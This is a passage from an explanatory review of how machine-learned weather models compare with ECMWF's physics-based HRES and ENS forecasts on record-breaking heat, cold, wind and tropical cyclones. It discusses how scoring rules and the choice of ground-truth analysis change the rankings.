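Selection cannot explain everything that Zhang and colleagues found. The last column of the table describes a single run of a perfect model, which varies as much as real weather. Its random departure from the average is unrelated to that of the real weather, so on the hottest days it is also 1.5 °C too cool on average, and its RMSE is higher than the honest forecast's. A realistic single run has no advantage on days picked this way unless it tends to be too hot or has better information.

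The effect of selection also shrinks as forecasts improve. When errors fall from 2.0 to 1.0 °C, the shortfall on the hottest fifth of days drops from 1.5 to 0.4 °C. The effect should be weakest in the first days of a forecast, but HRES had its largest lead then.

To avoid this dilemma, Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast only where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better. This test removes the reward for overforecasting, but it leaves far fewer events and drops every case in which only one model forecast a record, including records that GraphCast missed and false alarms that only HRES produced.

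### How the ground truth decides the temperature result

The choice of ground truth better explains the gap in the first days, when differences between analyses matter most. Zhang and colleagues scored each model against the analysis it starts from, as is common, but they picked the records using ERA5 alone. An ERA5 value can break a record partly because ERA5 is wrong that day, and no model can forecast that error. The learned models were scored against that same ERA5 value, while HRES was scored against its own analysis, which was slightly less extreme than ERA5 during those heat and cold records.

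The study also used the operational analysis as the truth for all models, both to identify records and to score forecasts. HRES again beat the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. This test probably favours HRES, however, because the record limits still came from ERA5. The operational analysis exceeded the wind limits 338,235 times in 2020, over six times as often as ERA5 did. Many of these cases probably reflect a lasting difference between the 9 km operational analysis and the 31 km ERA5 rather than unusual weather, and HRES reproduces that difference.

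For 2020, Van Velthoven and colleagues separately varied the analysis used to pick the records and the analysis used to measure the errors, on the 1.5-degree grid. The table shows the ranking by RMSE for forecasts two days ahead, on records picked with ERA5.

| Records in 2020 | Errors measured against ERA5 | Errors measured against HRES's analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all beat HRES | HRES best |
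| Cold | GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi all beat HRES | HRES best |
| Wind | HRES best | HRES best |

Both columns use the same forecasts and events, so the change in ground truth alone reverses the ranking for temperature. The reversal for heat remained when the comparison included only records that both HRES and the learned model had forecast. This undermines the claim that HRES is generally better on record heat and cold, though the test used a coarser grid and so does not exactly repeat the original.

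HRES's lead on wind is more robust, holding for every combination of analyses and every lead time tested. It is also consistent with the low bias in wind speed that comes from averaging the two wind components. But for wind records that both models had forecast, the learned models did better when evaluated against ERA5, so HRES's advantage is specific to the strength of winds that did break a record.

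### Scoring extremes without discarding the other days

A score can concentrate on extremes and still count false alarms. The threshold-weighted CRPS does this by looking at forecast probabilities only above a threshold *t*, such as the old record:

$$\text{twCRPS}_t(F,y)=\int_t^{\infty}\left(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\right)^2dz$$

The term in bold is 1 if the outcome *y* is at most *z* and 0 otherwise. In practice, the scorer replaces every value below the threshold with the threshold, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then calculates the ordinary CRPS. The score includes every day of the test year. For cold records, the integral covers the values below the threshold instead.

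Suppose the July record is 30 °C, and the high on a given July day is equally likely to be 33 °C or 27 °C.

| Forecast | Score if it reaches 33 °C | Score if it reaches 27 °C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 °C for certain | 3.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 32 °C for certain | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 28 °C or 32 °C, half each | 1.5 | 0.5 | **1.0** |

The forecast of 32 °C would score best if only record-breaking days were counted. Over all days, it scores no better than the forecast that never predicts a record, and the forecast that reflects the uncertainty scores better than both.

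Biegert and colleagues combined this score with the potential CRPS, which converts each single-valued forecast into the best possible probabilities. They took record limits from ERA5 for 1979 to 2019, used ERA5 as the truth for every model, and tested 2020 forecasts of temperature, wind, pressure and rain on the 1.5-degree grid. GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time from one to ten days. FuXi also did well, and Pangu-Weather was competitive on wind. The ranking barely changed as they raised the threshold from ordinary values to records.

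Two other results from the study make this less decisive. When the team used the operational analysis both to start the models and as the truth, GraphCast was still generally ahead, but that version had trained on data that included 2020. Pangu-Weather, which had not trained on 2020 data, beat HRES mainly on record winds and record low pressure. At single grid points, the differences were mostly too small to detect with one year of data. For values above the local 99th percentile, no model was significantly better than all the others in 93.5 percent of the combinations of place, variable and lead time.

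A parallel study by Biegert, Allen, Zhang and Lerch covers records in 2022, a year outside the training data of the GraphCast version used. It compared HRES with operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora on heat, cold and wind, with the same analysis as starting point and truth for all. According to the summary by Biegert and colleagues, the result depended on the score:

- On the days when a record occurred, HRES did better.
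- On the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead at longer ones.
- On a threshold-weighted version of squared error, which also counts false alarms, HRES was worst at longer lead times.

The learned models forecast records less often than HRES did. Most of their error came from missed records, while most of HRES's came from false alarms. According to a breakdown of the scores, the changes in ranking came mainly from badly scaled forecasts, and much less from differences in how well the models distinguished record days from other days. The learned models' forecasts rose ahead of record weather, but often not far enough to cross the record threshold.

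### A warning has to be issued

The potential CRPS measures how good a model's forecasts could be after correction, but people act on the warnings they receive. Suppose a weather service warns the public whenever its model forecasts 35 °C, and the model forecasts 33 °C before most days that reach 36 °C. A forecaster who knows about this bias could lower the trigger to 33 °C, but a phone app that shows the raw output would give no warning. For the app's users, the missed records that Zhang and colleagues counted are the relevant result, even if the same model has the best potential CRPS.

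Records are also the hardest case for the correction. The conversion used for the potential CRPS builds its probabilities only from outcomes in the data it was fitted to. If a service fits the conversion to past years, every new record gets a probability of zero, because no past value lies beyond it. Biegert and colleagues show that every model then gets the same score, equal to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The potential scores for records therefore measure the information in the forecasts, and no service could reach them with this method. Correction methods that extend the distribution beyond past values, such as a fitted bell curve, avoid the problem but rely on an assumed shape for the tail.

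### Learned ensembles and record heat

An ensemble doesn't need this kind of conversion, because it can give a record a 20 percent chance even when its average is well below the record. Two studies from October 2026, both covering 2022, tested whether learned ensembles estimate such chances better than ENS.

Wessel and colleagues compared ENS with WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast on forecasts of heat over land, up to five days ahead on the 0.25-degree grid. They also corrected ENS statistically, using a method fitted to its 2018 and 2019 forecasts. They used the Brier score to evaluate each system's probability that a record would be broken, with HRES's own analysis as the main ground truth.

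| Forecasts of record heat | ENS, raw | ENS, corrected | GenCast | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score over raw ENS, three days ahead | – | 14% | 21% | 24% |
| Records hotter than every member, 12 hours to five days ahead | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |
| Records forecast for each one observed, three days ahead | 0.68 | 1.39 | about 1.05 | 1.03 |

The last row shows the ratio of forecast to observed records, the inverse of the study's ratio, so a value above one means too many records were forecast. The corrected ENS illustrates the forecaster's dilemma. It missed as few records as WeatherNext 2, but did so by forecasting nearly 40 percent too many. WeatherNext 2 was about 12 percent better on the Brier score, which penalizes false alarms.

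The heat wave of July 2022 is an example of a missed record. On 19 July, London was hotter than any ENS member had forecast either 36 or 12 hours ahead. The learned ensembles, particularly GenCast, still gave the observed temperature a substantial probability.

Wessel and colleagues argue that HRES did well on records in earlier studies because a single run does not shrink towards the average. But on record days in 2022, HRES was hotter than the ENS mean more than 80 percent of the time. A member of a perfect ensemble would have been hotter about half the time, even on those days, so something else must have helped HRES or held back ENS. One possible cause is that HRES ran at the 9 km resolution of the analysis used as the truth, while ENS still ran on a coarser grid. That would also inflate the learned ensembles' lead over ENS, since both had trained on the finer analysis. ECMWF has since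 moved ENS to the 9 km grid and improved its temperature forecasts, so the gap is probably smaller now.

#### The same forecasts against other truths

ERA5 and HRES's analysis often differ on whether a record occurred. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES's analysis, but only 317,268 in both. With ERA5 as the ground truth instead of HRES's analysis, the learned ensembles lost most of their lead over ENS. They still did better than ENS on records at 12 UTC, which is daytime over most land, but ENS had the better Brier score at 00 UTC. Much of the loss came from mountains, where models tuned to the finer analysis reproduce detail that ERA5 smooths away.

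The result was reversed for an older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, which clearly beat ENS when scored against ERA5 but was the worst model when scored against HRES's analysis. Models compare better with their rivals when the ground truth is the data they were trained on.

At 5,778 weather stations, with records taken from each station's own history, WeatherNext 2 improved on ENS's Brier score for record heat by 10 percent three days ahead and by 19 percent at three and a half days. GenCast improved on it by 7 and 16 percent. Both learned ensembles completely missed 50 to 52 percent of station records, compared with 62 to 63 percent for ENS. The station result is the best evidence in the study, because neither learned model trained directly on these readings. The learned models' leads are smaller than when forecasts are scored against HRES's analysis, as one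 would expect at single points, but both models still beat ENS.

#### Far beyond the record

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, against ENS. They scored all cases of heat, cold and wind at lead times of two to ten days with the threshold-weighted CRPS. They then moved the threshold past the old record in steps, measuring its depth beyond the record in standard deviations of that month's hottest value from year to year. If July's hottest value at some place has a standard deviation of 1.5 °C and the record is 38 °C, a depth of two puts the threshold at 41 °C.

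With ERA5 as the truth, all four learned ensembles beat ENS on heat and cold records at every lead time. Two days ahead, their scores were 18 to 34 percent better for heat and 34 to 41 percent better for cold. At ten days, their heat scores were only 2 to 10 percent better. Three of them also beat ENS on wind records, by 16 to 19 percent at two days, but the small GenCast was 29 percent worse.

At a depth of two, the lead for heat two days ahead grew to between 55 and 62 percent. This is limited evidence against a cap, because the year had only 28 cases of such heat, and they may belong to a handful of heat waves. Most of the gain came from days when no record fell. ENS forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, and the learned ensembles gained mainly by avoiding those false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's CRPS was about 18 percent worse than that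 of ENS.

ENS forecast far too many extreme heat records in this study but too few in the study by Wessel and colleagues. The two studies used different record depths, grids and ground truths, and ENS may cross ERA5's limits in some places simply because its own climate is warmer there than ERA5's. The cold results are more convincing because, at a depth of two, all four learned ensembles also had lower errors in the cases where the extreme cold occurred.

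When scored against HRES's analysis, the learned ensembles' results again depended on their training. Across all temperatures two days ahead, the three ensembles trained on ERA5 had a CRPS 43 to 61 percent worse than ENS's, while WeatherNext 2, which was fine-tuned on HRES's analysis, had one 31 percent better. On heat records, the three ERA5-trained models generally did worse than ENS at the old record but mostly did better further above it.

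Neither study shows that learned models can extrapolate to every kind of record. The United Kingdom's first 40 °C day, in July 2022, was a national record, but a model trained on global data would have had many such days from Spain in its training set. Zhang and colleagues mention that GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rain of 2024 well, perhaps because it resembled past storms elsewhere. Heat that no place on Earth with a similar climate has yet experienced would be a harder test, but such records are too rare to support statistics. According to Physics World, the team behind the HRES result is now testing learned ensembles as well.

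### Individual disasters, checked against observations

Averages over thousands of grid cells can hide how a model does on a particular disaster. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) covers heat waves, freezes, outbreaks of severe thunderstorms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain) from 2020 to 2024. It uses station readings and storm reports as ground truth where possible. To limit the forecaster's dilemma, it also includes days with only marginal heat, cold or storms, on which a model that always predicts disaster would do badly. Brightband, which develops learned weather models, helped create the benchmark.

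The models tested were HRES, AIFS, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and an updated FourCastNet. All the learned models beat HRES on the marginal temperature days, but results on the real heat waves varied by region and event. For the deadly Pacific Northwest heat wave of summer 2021, AIFS was the only learned model to beat HRES on the highest temperature at every lead time. None of the learned models beat HRES on the overnight low, which matters because people cannot recover from the heat when nights stay hot. AIFS's success on this event is hard to interpret because AIFS 1.1 was fine-tuned on data that include 2021. If the benchmark used a version with similar training, its training data included this heat wave.

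In freezes, all the models forecast the lowest temperatures poorly at long lead times, and AIFS improved fastest as the event approached. Global models are too coarse to show individual thunderstorms, so the benchmark evaluates their forecasts of where the air is unstable enough, and the wind changes enough with height, to support severe storms. The learned models outlined these areas better than HRES and had fewer false alarms on outbreak days, but they overpredicted the risk on marginal days. They also matched the area of atmospheric rivers better in almost every case, but that comparison used ERA5 as the truth, which favours models trained on it.

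Some weather dangers depend on variables that a model does not forecast. Humid heat is more dangerous than dry heat because sweat evaporates more slowly, but GraphCast and Pangu-Weather do not forecast humidity at 2 metres. *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) examined the 2023 humid heat wave in South Asia using a substitute for the missing variable. The learned models underestimated the highest danger levels over Bangladesh, an error that temperature scores alone would not have revealed.

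### Tropical cyclones

Tropical cyclones have their own ground truth, called the best track. After a storm, forecasters use all the available observations to reconstruct its position, lowest pressure and strongest wind every few hours. The best track does not come from a forecast model's grid, so it does not favour either kind of model the way an analysis can. It is still an estimate, and the wind is especially uncertain for storms far from land that no aircraft visited.

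Forecast evaluations measure errors in a cyclone's track and intensity separately. Track error is the distance between the forecast and real centres, and intensity error is the difference in the strongest wind or the lowest pressure. Large wind systems steer a cyclone, and learned models forecast those well. Its intensity depends on processes in a core that may be only a few tens of kilometres wide, about the width of a single ERA5 grid cell, so a model trained on ERA5 learns from few cyclones as intense as the real ones.

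In a summary of the evidence, Zhang and colleagues report that several learned models, including Pangu-Weather and GraphCast, had smaller cyclone track errors than HRES, but that learned models had larger intensity errors than operational physics-based forecasts. In the most extreme storms, learned models tend to forecast central pressures that are too high. Better training data can reduce this error. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which FourCastNet's cyclone forecasts improved substantially when its training data included the strongest storms, which supports their argument that learned models have trouble forecasting events absent from their training data.

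McGovern and colleagues compared the learned models with HRES for 98 cyclones at the moment each first made landfall.

| At first landfall | Western Hemisphere | Eastern Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest pressure | Learned models mostly better than HRES, less so at long lead times | – |
| Strongest wind | – | Learned models worse than HRES throughout |
| Time and place | Mixed | Mixed |

The lead on pressure in the Western Hemisphere is surprising given the earlier results, and it may reflect newer models or the particular storms. The wind result in the Eastern Hemisphere fits the general pattern. The learned models' usual advantage on track was not consistent for landfall position, and results varied widely between storms. GraphCast settled on the final track of Hurricane Beryl (2024) early, while all the learned models had trouble with the early track of Typhoon Yagi (2024).

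All 98 storms in the benchmark made landfall, and it includes no comparison set of marginal cyclones. It therefore would not penalize a model that forecasts too many landfalls or too many strong storms. Those false alarms matter almost as much as misses to a coastal city deciding whether to evacuate.
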